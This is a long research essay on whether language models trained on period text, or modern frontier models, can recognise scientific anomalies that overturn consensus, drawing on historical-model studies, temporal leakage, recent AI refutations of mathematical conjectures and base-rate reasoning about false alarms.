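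It may be less than that. In the late 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a great succession of independent pulses in the ether, the medium thought to carry light. Stokes's pulses were ordinary disturbances that spread out as they travelled, whereas Einstein's packets stay together and their energy depends on the light's frequency. A model trained on the physics of the 1890s could have taken the phrase from discussions of X-rays, but a judge who knows quantum theory will be tempted to read Einstein's idea into it. One could distinguish the two ideas by asking the model what follows from its description, for example whether brighter light should produce faster electrons.

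Hla observed that the model favoured classical terms, and that further training on the physics of the period appeared to strengthen this tendency. Physics texts are where a learner would find most of the anomalies, but they contain far more successful applications of classical physics than failures, and they describe even the failures in classical terms. A model that learns to predict these texts better will therefore become more inclined to write in the same terms.

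A model trained on Classical Chinese similarly turned unfamiliar things into subjects its training texts already discussed. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that the model explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin through the rules for ritual jade. Asked whether a cat could be emperor, it said yes and went on to discuss filial piety. Its grammar was perfect. These were questions about unfamiliar words, which is a different task from explaining an unfamiliar measurement.

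Hla's observation is worth checking with numbers. mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* includes three versions of a model, saved at different points during five passes through a collection of pre-1900 physics. An experimenter could give each version the same problem and compare the probabilities it assigns to a classical answer and a non-classical one. If the classical answer became relatively more probable from one version to the next, that would be good evidence that more training on consensus text makes a model less able to depart from the consensus.

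### Which of the observations were old evidence

Whether Hla's test involves old evidence depends on what the model had already read. In the most famous experiment of this kind, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried in 1887 to measure the Earth's motion through the ether and found practically none. Physicists argued about the result for the rest of the century. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz each proposed that objects shrink slightly in their direction of motion, by just enough to hide the effect of the Earth's movement. A model trained on text up to 1899 could therefore have learned about the anomaly together with an explanation that reconciled it with the ether.

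The findings about the photoelectric effect that conflicted with accepted physics, by contrast, came after 1900. Heinrich Hertz had noticed in 1887 that ultraviolet light makes sparks jump more easily, but Philipp Lenard did not report until 1902 that brighter light releases more electrons without making any of them faster. A model trained only on text from before 1900 could not have seen Lenard's result, so a prompt that states it gives the model new evidence, and ordinary conditionalization applies.

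| Observation | In print before 1900? | What writers of the time made of it |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of the Earth's motion through the ether | Yes, from 1887 | Proposed that moving objects shrink |
| Equality of inertial and gravitational mass | Yes, since Newton | Treated it as a well-confirmed law |
| Radioactivity | Yes, from 1896 | Wondered where the energy came from |
| The glow of hot bodies departs from the accepted formula at long wavelengths | Barely, from late 1899 | Had hardly begun to discuss it |
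| Brighter light does not release faster electrons | No, Lenard reported it in 1902 | Nothing |

Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which is not in the table because it is not an observation. Someone in a closed elevator cannot tell whether they feel gravity or the elevator is accelerating upwards. This follows from the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which any physicist of 1899 knew. Einstein's insight was that this equality mattered, and the thought experiment gave the model that insight.

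The 1900 cutoff is not strict. Hla says that the additional physics texts used to train the model in the physics experiments date from before 1905. Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy in December 1900, and Lenard had also published his results by 1905. If the English texts of those five years discussed either, the model may have seen the photoelectric puzzle or part of its solution during training. Hla writes that his standard base model also "includes some post-1900 data". He built a second series of models from earlier text only, and lists the same training stages for it.

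The prompts also put observations next to assumptions and asked which assumption fails. This revealed that there was a contradiction, which facts produced it and which assumptions might be wrong, all of which a model would normally have to work out for itself. The model still had to choose the right assumption to blame, which is Duhem's problem, and then invent a replacement. If a prompt lists five assumptions, a model that guesses will choose the right one a fifth of the time. It would be much harder to read Lenard's result in the middle of a long article about vacuum tubes and realize that it counts against the wave theory of light.

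Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for explaining why classical physics fails may teach it to give that conclusion whatever the evidence. A fair test would include observations that classical physics explains, such as the position of Neptune, and check that the model does not treat them as evidence against the theory. Rewards can also give the model information from after its training text was written. A judge that only marks answers right or wrong transmits at most one bit per answer, but a few hundred marks based on knowledge of photons could do a lot to steer a model towards describing light as separate pulses.

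### How surprised the models are by later events

Two larger historical models have broader aims. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. It mentions Hassabis's question as one that such models might eventually answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913.

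Both groups checked the cutoff by measuring surprisal, which is how improbable a text is according to a model. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal, in bits per byte (in English, a byte is roughly one character), on almost 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature. The average rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on several models, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. They also asked each model about 1,744 of the events, and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the year and some accurate detail not in the question.

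| Model | Text up to | Bits per byte, earlier events | Bits per byte, later events | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.23 | 1.62 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.54 | 2.19 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

These figures are for the versions trained to answer questions. For talkie, a 100-character description of an event after the cutoff takes about 55 more bits to encode than one of an event before it, which makes it about 2⁵⁵ times less probable.

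Such a rise in surprisal is weaker evidence of a cutoff than it appears. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model whose training text ends in 1840, tested on histories compiled later. Surprisal rose gradually, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles that make up most of the model's later material stop in 1820. Surprisal also rose in other models of older text whose training data did not end in 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained the history used in the test. Some of the increase must therefore come from changes in the writing or the subject matter. Luo and colleagues have a useful check against this, since a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such rise on their events.

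Even a perfect curve would not measure whether an anomaly counts against a theory. A sentence about a television broadcast is surprising to talkie because it contains an unfamiliar word, and one about a revolution may be surprising because the country did not exist when the training text was written. Neither sentence has to contradict anything the model learned. A report of Mercury's anomaly does count against Newton's law, but it would hardly be surprising to a model trained on text up to 1913.

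Levine and colleagues' experiment with computer programs is better evidence of whether a historical model can use something new. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for others. The models wrote some correct programs, but all of these were either one line long or slight changes to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the function that decodes it, which required changing a plus sign to a minus. That is a very small step, but it suggests that a historical model can make sensible use of unfamiliar notation in its prompt, as it would need to if someone showed it Einstein's equations.

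### How later text gets in

A 1911 test is invalid if the training text mentions general relativity, so a sceptic would first look for temporal leakage, later information that gets into the training data by mistake. Leakage is hard to prevent. Levine and colleagues trained a program to filter out anachronistic documents, but an early version of talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to Zhang, it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly.

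Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their probable sources. One leak was the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which appeared in *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The other, in an earlier version of the model, was information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. Library catalogues often date a periodical by its first issue, and these two began in 1882 and 1789, so every later volume passed the date filter. Many physics journals are just as old. If a catalogue dated one of them this way, a model with a 1913 cutoff would also be trained on decades of later papers on relativity.

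Other leaks come from introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books. Scanning can cause leaks too. Levine and colleagues found that the most accurate programs for reading scanned pages, which are themselves modern AI models, sometimes insert modern facts into the text. For talkie, they instead used older software, which makes many more mistakes. In their experiments, a model trained on this software's raw output achieved only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70 percent. Scanning errors can do more harm to the record of an anomaly than to a novel, because an anomaly may consist of a single number, and misreading 43 as 48 would change the evidence.

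Modern influence can also enter during the last stage of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers while talkie learned to follow instructions, and Levine and colleagues accept that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. An earlier version wrote in bulleted lists after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, and every answer in their training conversations uses only words from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But modern models helped them write some of the questions and select the examples, so the separation from modern influence is still incomplete.

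In Luo and colleagues' test, the models almost never recalled events from after their cutoffs. Even when the test required only some correct detail and not the year, talkie succeeded on 0.9 percent of later events, or about nine of 1,025. This does not rule out leakage, because the test can detect leaked text only if the model recalls it. GPT-1900 recalled only 5.6 percent of the events before its cutoff. If its training data included text about 25 of the 1,246 later events and it recalled those at the same rate, it would get one or two right, and the test would report a leakage rate of about 0.1 percent. The reported rate was 0.0 percent, although GPT-1900's developer says its data include text from after 1900.

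The harm a leak does depends on the experiment. A few stray pages on relativity would probably not make a model believe the theory, since Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents to implant a belief. But the model could repeat a phrase from those pages, such as "curved space", and a judge might mistake it for a discovery. The pages could also state that relativity explains Mercury's orbit, so a model that appeared to work out the connection might only be repeating it.

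### What a small model's failure can show

GPT-1900 is a weak model. Luo and colleagues gave the historical models difficult multiple-choice questions from school science. Guessing would get about 25 percent right. The base version of GPT-1900 scored 23.9 percent, TypewriterLM 27.9 and talkie 35.6, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6. A model that cannot answer these questions will not reconstruct quantum theory, whether or not it is biased toward classical physics. Hla's model may have failed on his problems simply because it reasons badly.

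The comparison is a little unfair to the historical models, because the questions are in modern English and assume modern knowledge. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, about everyday situations, in old-fashioned prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3 to 36.0 percent and TypewriterLM's from 36.2 to 40.0. Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0, only slightly above talkie's 52.3. Levine and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared talkie with a "modern twin", a model of the same design that they trained on web pages with the same amount of computing. Removing the questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the two, and their scores on language and simple arithmetic were close.

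So period text does not by itself make a model stupid, and larger historical models should be better, but the supply of text limits how capable they can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. They planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still counted talkie among the largest historical models. A model for a 1911 test that excludes later text would have nearly twenty years less text to train on than talkie had. Science also makes up a small part of some of these collections. Papers from the Royal Society contribute only 0.13 percent of TypewriterLM's training data, though some of its books cover science.

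*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that either outcome of a 1911 test would be valuable, because success would show a path towards AI-assisted discovery and failure would teach us about AI and physics. At the current size of historical models, only success would be very informative. If a model with 3 billion parameters and demonstrably clean data derived general relativity, hardly anyone would doubt that a larger one could. When such a model fails, the most likely explanation is its small size. Zahavy's argument that language models lack the kind of inference Einstein needed also predicts failure, but a model this small would probably fail even if he were wrong, so the result does not support his argument.

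Small models are much better suited to comparisons with one another. Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of historical models, to reconstruct what people of a period believed, but it would also suit such comparisons. Luo and colleagues report that its models were trained on 80 billion tokens and have different cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A researcher could ask the earliest model and a later one whether Newton's law of gravitation is exact and compare their answers. The difference would reflect everything published in between, including general relativity and the results of the 1919 eclipse, so it would not isolate the effect of Mercury's anomaly. For that, developers would have to train two models with a 1913 cutoff, one of them without any report of the anomalous 43 arcseconds, and show both general relativity. Such retraining is far more practical at a few billion parameters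 than at the size of a frontier model.

Frontier models have the opposite problem: they are capable enough but already know the answers. On *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, recent reasoning models scored above 90 percent at filling gaps in passages and answering knowledge questions, and up to 71.7 percent at writing passages that might have appeared in a given setting. Talkie did not do especially well, even though it was trained only on historical text. It was only moderately good at matching the style of a particular decade, and the newest GPT models were better at it. But a modern model that can imitate the writing of 1911 still knows what came later. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling such a model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably work, particularly when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. The model might avoid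 the word "relativity" but still focus on Mercury because of what it knows.

An alternative is to test frontier models on discoveries made after their training ended. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests models on questions about recent scientific developments and on open research problems, for which they have to propose an approach. It gives no credit for answers that contain information from after the cutoff. These tests use strong models and discoveries that had not yet been made when the models were trained, a combination that no historical model can offer. However, most scientific developments extend what people already believe, so a model could forecast many of them correctly without treating a known fact as evidence against the consensus.

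## Looking for flawed assumptions in a model's own period

Researchers who test a model trained on texts up to 1911 know that Mercury's orbit mattered and that most other oddities of the time did not. Nobody yet knows which anomalies of 2026 matter. For example, the dark matter that physicists use to explain the motions of galaxies may turn out to exist, like Neptune, or not, like Vulcan, the planet once proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. A present-day model has read the measurements together with the dark matter explanation, much as a model of 1911 would have read about Mercury's orbit together with Seeliger's proposal that dust near the Sun explained it.

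To be useful here, a model has to be able to contradict its sources, and do so mostly when they are wrong. There is now very good evidence from mathematics that models can contradict their sources, but much less evidence that they can tell which claims to contradict.

### Refuting what the experts believed

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The method students learn takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody found one that needed a smaller fixed power of n. Nor did anyone find a power smaller than n³ for the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Computer scientists came to assume that no such improvement exists for either problem, and used the assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, in *Preprocessed 3SUM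 for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, call the 3SUM hypothesis "central" to their field. As late as June 2026, Pant and Williams (2026), in *Beating Trivial Time for Tricky Triangle Tasks*, cited it as the reason to think the obvious methods for several network problems were close to the best possible.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved both hypotheses that October by lowering the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the one for shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, this would save about 1 percent of the steps even if the new method had no extra overhead, so the result's importance is theoretical. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm. An employee had asked an internal model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard, so the task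 was based on the consensus view. The model instead found a fast way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input.

The algorithm combines existing ideas. Earlier researchers had shown how to reduce 3SUM and shortest paths to multiplying an N-by-D table of numbers by a D-by-N table when only some of the N² entries in the result are needed. Computing N²/√D entries one at a time takes about N²√D steps, while computing the whole table takes about N². Claude adapted a 1982 multiplication method by leaving out the steps needed only for unwanted entries. The published version takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, provided D is small enough. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other multiplication formulas and failed.

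In May 2026 another model refuted a famous conjecture in geometry. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of pairs is n raised to a power slightly above 1, and that power falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model, which it was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems, had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

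*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), rewrites the proof and discusses why people had missed it. Erdős had always said that the conjecture was true, and most people who worked on it tried to prove it. Tim Gowers had thought about the problem a little but had never thought to look for a counterexample. He suggests that the hint "look for a counterexample" should count as more than one bit of information, because experts thought a counterexample so unlikely. For an expert who saw a 5% chance that the conjecture was false, for instance, the hint carried 4.3 bits. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of suitable experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but they had no particular reason to look. Most of the model's recorded reasoning was a search for a counterexample.

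Other long-standing beliefs were refuted in the same year. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture in July. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. This 1999 hypothesis assumes that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size.

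So training on a consensus does not prevent a model from refuting it. Models can also support what experts already believe. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes an AI proof ruling out a class of quantum speedups that most experts had never believed in.

### Why physics is harder

The refuted beliefs were all labeled as unproved. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. A model that reads about a conjecture learns that the conjecture might be false, whereas the physics texts of 1911 mostly presented Newton's law as established.

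Mathematicians can also check a refutation. Claude used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to verify the main results on 3SUM and shortest paths. A model can therefore try a hundred unlikely ideas at little risk, because the checker will reject invalid proofs. No such program can check whether dark matter, like the planet Vulcan, is a nonexistent thing proposed to explain observations that actually require a new theory of gravity.

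Neither the 3SUM refutation nor the geometric one began with a recorded fact that experts had been explaining away. Erdős's grid uses the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model instead used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Sawin explains that the most natural generalization of the grid gives Erdős's figure again for any single number system, so trying a few would not have cast doubt on the conjecture. Mathematicians had also proved that the conjecture holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance, which was indirect evidence for it. For 3SUM, theorists had proved that about n² steps are necessary in some restricted models of computation. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention earlier indications that some of these models were too restricted, but those indications weakened the support for the hypothesis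 without contradicting it.

In both cases, familiar facts acquired a new meaning. The geometric model's reasoning included the idea that the best arrangements might involve enormously complicated numbers, and that this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". In the 3SUM case, computer scientists had proved for many pairs of problems that a fast method for one would give a fast method for the other, and had used these links as evidence that the problems were hard. When one of the problems turned out to be easier than expected, the same links produced faster methods for many of the others. Einstein similarly found a new meaning in the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, although he had no proof checker to confirm that he was right.

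The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted by Zhang, calls the geometric result real conceptual progress that introduced some small new abstractions. But he thinks it combined ideas already in the literature and was not a leap like Einstein's. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) considers AI's capacity for paradigm shifts unproven, yet lists freedom from confirmation bias among its advantages. That advantage is doubtful, given the experiments in which models kept their answers after the evidence contradicted them.

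Wood adds that a published success does not show how often AI has produced incorrect proofs. Without that rate, nobody can say how seriously to take a model's output when it contradicts an accepted belief.

### New questions that sound old

Outside mathematics, a model would often have to tell people whether an idea is worth pursuing, and it may make a new idea sound like an old one. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested this with 40 research questions from papers that a 2026 conference had accepted as new. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind excluded them from the models' searches. Zyskind asked six frontier systems whether anyone had studied each question, once for an ordinary answer and once for a plain yes or no, with the same retrieved papers both times.

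GPT-6-Astra correctly answered no for 98 percent of the questions, but it clearly said the question was open in only 8 percent of its ordinary answers. In most of the others, it conceded that the question was open but described earlier work as having answered most of it. Across the six systems, the gap between these two percentages ranged from 30 to 90 points. The systems were much clearer about questions that somebody had already answered. When they had the relevant paper, they plainly said that the question had been answered in 88 to 100 percent of ordinary answers.

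More capable models tended to have larger gaps. Zyskind gave 22 models the same papers and compared their results with their scores on a public index of ability. These scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy of the yes-or-no judgments and 0.81 with the size of the gap.

The six systems also exaggerated what particular papers had shown. On the 40 new questions, they described a paper as nearly answering the question 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When they checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions. If someone suggests that an old anomaly supports a new theory, a model could easily make the same mistake and describe the accepted explanation as more complete than it is. But Zyskind tested whether questions were new, not whether accepted answers were wrong, and most new papers don't challenge their field's assumptions.

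The models usually had the right judgment, so changing the answer format was enough to make it clear. Zyskind assembled answers from a template that gives the yes-or-no judgment first and then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered. This raised Astra's share of clear answers from 8 to 95 percent. In a version of the test where all six systems read the same papers, just asking them to begin with their judgment raised the share only from 52 to 63 percent, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly settled.

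### Surprising papers

A researcher can also measure how much probability a model assigns to a text instead of relying on the model's advice. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) used five open models to calculate the perplexity of more than two million papers' abstracts. They tested each model on papers published soon after its training ended. Perplexity increases with the average surprisal of an abstract's words.

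Papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity than others. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists named as surprising also had higher perplexity than those the panel found unsurprising. Among 297,101 journal papers, those with high perplexity were more likely to be accepted either very quickly or very slowly. Reviewers of high-perplexity conference papers used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often. With each one-unit increase in the logarithm of perplexity, the odds that the US military research agency DARPA had supported a paper at least doubled, while the odds for the National Institutes of Health fell by at least 43 percent.

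But high perplexity is a poor guide to whether a paper is right. Zhang and Evans found that the most perplexing papers were overrepresented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. Among 8,005 conference papers, average ratings rose with perplexity, but in the weakest case the correlation was 0.03, which accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in ratings. In the humanities, the least surprising work was the most celebrated.

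The method is also unlikely to find old anomalies. A model trained on text up to 1911 would not have scored the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession as surprising. It would probably have given a high score to the equations of general relativity, but also to a lot of nonsense.

### Anomalies with ordinary causes

In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, but the main cause of the result was a badly connected fibre-optic cable in the timing system. The neutrinos travelled 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector in Italy and seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds too early, with an estimated uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. The anomaly was therefore about six times its uncertainty, which is not so different from the one in Mercury's orbit, which was nine times its uncertainty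 in Einstein's figures.

There was already evidence against the OPERA result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached the Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. This evidence was not conclusive, because the star's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, and a defender of the result could suppose that only energetic neutrinos travel faster than light. Physicists were still right to look for a fault in the equipment first.

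The Pioneer anomaly lasted longer. Two American spacecraft launched in the early 1970s were slowing slightly more than expected as they left the solar system. The unexplained acceleration was less than a billionth of a metre per second squared. After its discoverers published it in 1998, some physicists proposed changes to the law of gravity. In 2012 a detailed analysis traced the anomaly to the craft radiating more heat in one direction than in the other. Radiation carries momentum, so the uneven heat slowed them. An imbalance of about 65 watts is enough to produce the effect in a 250-kilogram craft, and the generators on each produced more than 2,000 watts of heat.

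If most anomalies have causes like these, most alarms from even a good test for the important ones will be false. Suppose 1 anomaly in 50 exposes a wrong core assumption, and a model flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 anomalies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes a wrong core assumption | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Has an ordinary cause | 98 | 882 | 980 |
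| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14 percent, are correct. Nobody knows the real figures, but here reducing false alarms would help more than catching more important anomalies. Flagging every important anomaly would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17 percent, while flagging just 1.6 percent of the ordinary anomalies would raise it to half.

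A test may still be worth using even if only 14 percent of its alarms are right. An investigator would have to follow up about seven alarms to find one important anomaly, compared with fifty anomalies chosen at random. That is worthwhile if each follow-up takes an AI agent a week, but perhaps not if each requires launching a satellite.

A second model could also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 57 percent of the anomalies that both flagged would be important. But models trained on much the same text are unlikely to err independently. The models in Zhang and Evans's study ranked papers by perplexity almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.93. If the second model always agreed with the first, the share would stay at 14 percent.

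### Listing separate explanations

One could ask a model to list the facts that an accepted theory explains with a separate assumption for each. Suppose there are three such facts, and each assumption has a probability of 0.2. A rival theory explains all three with one assumption, which also has a probability of 0.2. Any one of the facts is equally probable under both theories, so it favours neither. But if the accepted theory's assumptions are independent, all three facts together have a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, under that theory and 0.2 under the rival, which favours the rival by 25 to 1. Ptolemy's astronomy had this kind of weakness because it needed a separate coincidence with the Sun for each of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn.

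The calculation depends heavily on the assumptions being independent. Computer scientists had a long list of problems that nobody could solve faster, but the proven links between them meant that many shared the same obstacle. The failures were therefore weaker evidence of hardness than the same number of independent failures would have been. A long list also makes coincidences easy to find. A thousand facts contain about 166 million sets of three, and some rival theory will fit a few of those sets by luck.

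The evidence that language models could do this well is indirect. Zyskind's systems recognized most of their exaggerations when they checked one paper at a time, which suggests asking about each explanation separately rather than asking for a survey of the field. The experiment with faulty organisms suggests first asking what each theory predicts. Neither study shows that a model would list the right facts. It would be most likely to leave out facts that nobody called anomalies until a new theory explained them.

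### Withholding the accepted explanation

Another procedure is to show a model the data without their usual explanation. Zyskind tried something similar on questions altered so that no published paper answered them. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, the proportion of answers that hedged about whether the question was open fell from 61 to 33 percent.

The reduction was 47 points when the model did not recall the missing paper, but only 14 when it did. When models had only topical papers but named the missing one anyway, they hedged 81 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for other answers. Withholding dark matter from a description of a galaxy's rotation would therefore achieve little, because any current model would recognize the problem. An investigator could change the names and units, as in the experiment with invented proteins, or choose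 obscure facts that models recall less well.

A more serious difficulty is that the models' yes-or-no judgments hardly changed when Zyskind replaced the closest paper. They correctly called the questions open 97 percent of the time with that paper and 91 percent without it. Withholding it changed how the models described the question much more than what they concluded.

The accepted explanation for an anomaly is usually correct. A model given the Pioneer data without the heat calculation might well propose a new force. It would be more informative to present the data both with and without the explanation and examine what the explanation adds. If it predicts the size of the effect from independent measurements, as the heat calculation did, it is worth keeping. If it relies on a number chosen to fit the data, as Newcomb's did, the model's answer without it may be worth pursuing.

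A variation that takes less work leaves the explanation in and asks the model to argue against it. The model that refuted Erdős's conjecture succeeded partly because it worked on the side most experts had neglected. Llama likewise recognized an implanted law of gravity as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the mistake in a text. But a model asked to find a mistake will also report ones that aren't there, so one would have to make the same request about theories nobody has reason to doubt and see how often the model objects.

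### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Developers could also compare models trained on text up to different dates, which might show when writers stopped treating a fact as a problem. A model with an early cutoff might describe the Pioneer anomaly as unexplained, while one with a later cutoff might attribute it to heat. An investigator could then look for the publication that made the difference, and would find the 2012 analysis. If an anomaly had faded from the literature without anybody explaining it, the investigator would find no such publication and would have good reason to look at the anomaly again.

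This method cannot reveal an assumption that every writer in the period shared, such as the equality of the two masses. It also cannot show whether the later model's view is better supported, because a bad explanation can become popular as easily as a good one. Training several large models just for the comparison would be expensive, and models released at different times also differ in size and design.

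Historical models may be more useful for testing the other procedures. Researchers could give a model with a 1900 cutoff a list of the anomalies of its time, apply a procedure, and compare the anomalies it flags with what scientists later discovered. That would replace the invented figures of 80 and 10 percent with measurements, at least for a weak model. But few anomalies clearly exposed a wrong core assumption. If a procedure caught four out of five, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anything from 28 to 99 percent. The people compiling the list would also know which anomalies had mattered, and might describe those more carefully. The false positive rate would be easier to estimate because far more anomalies left the core assumptions intact, although historians have written much less about them.
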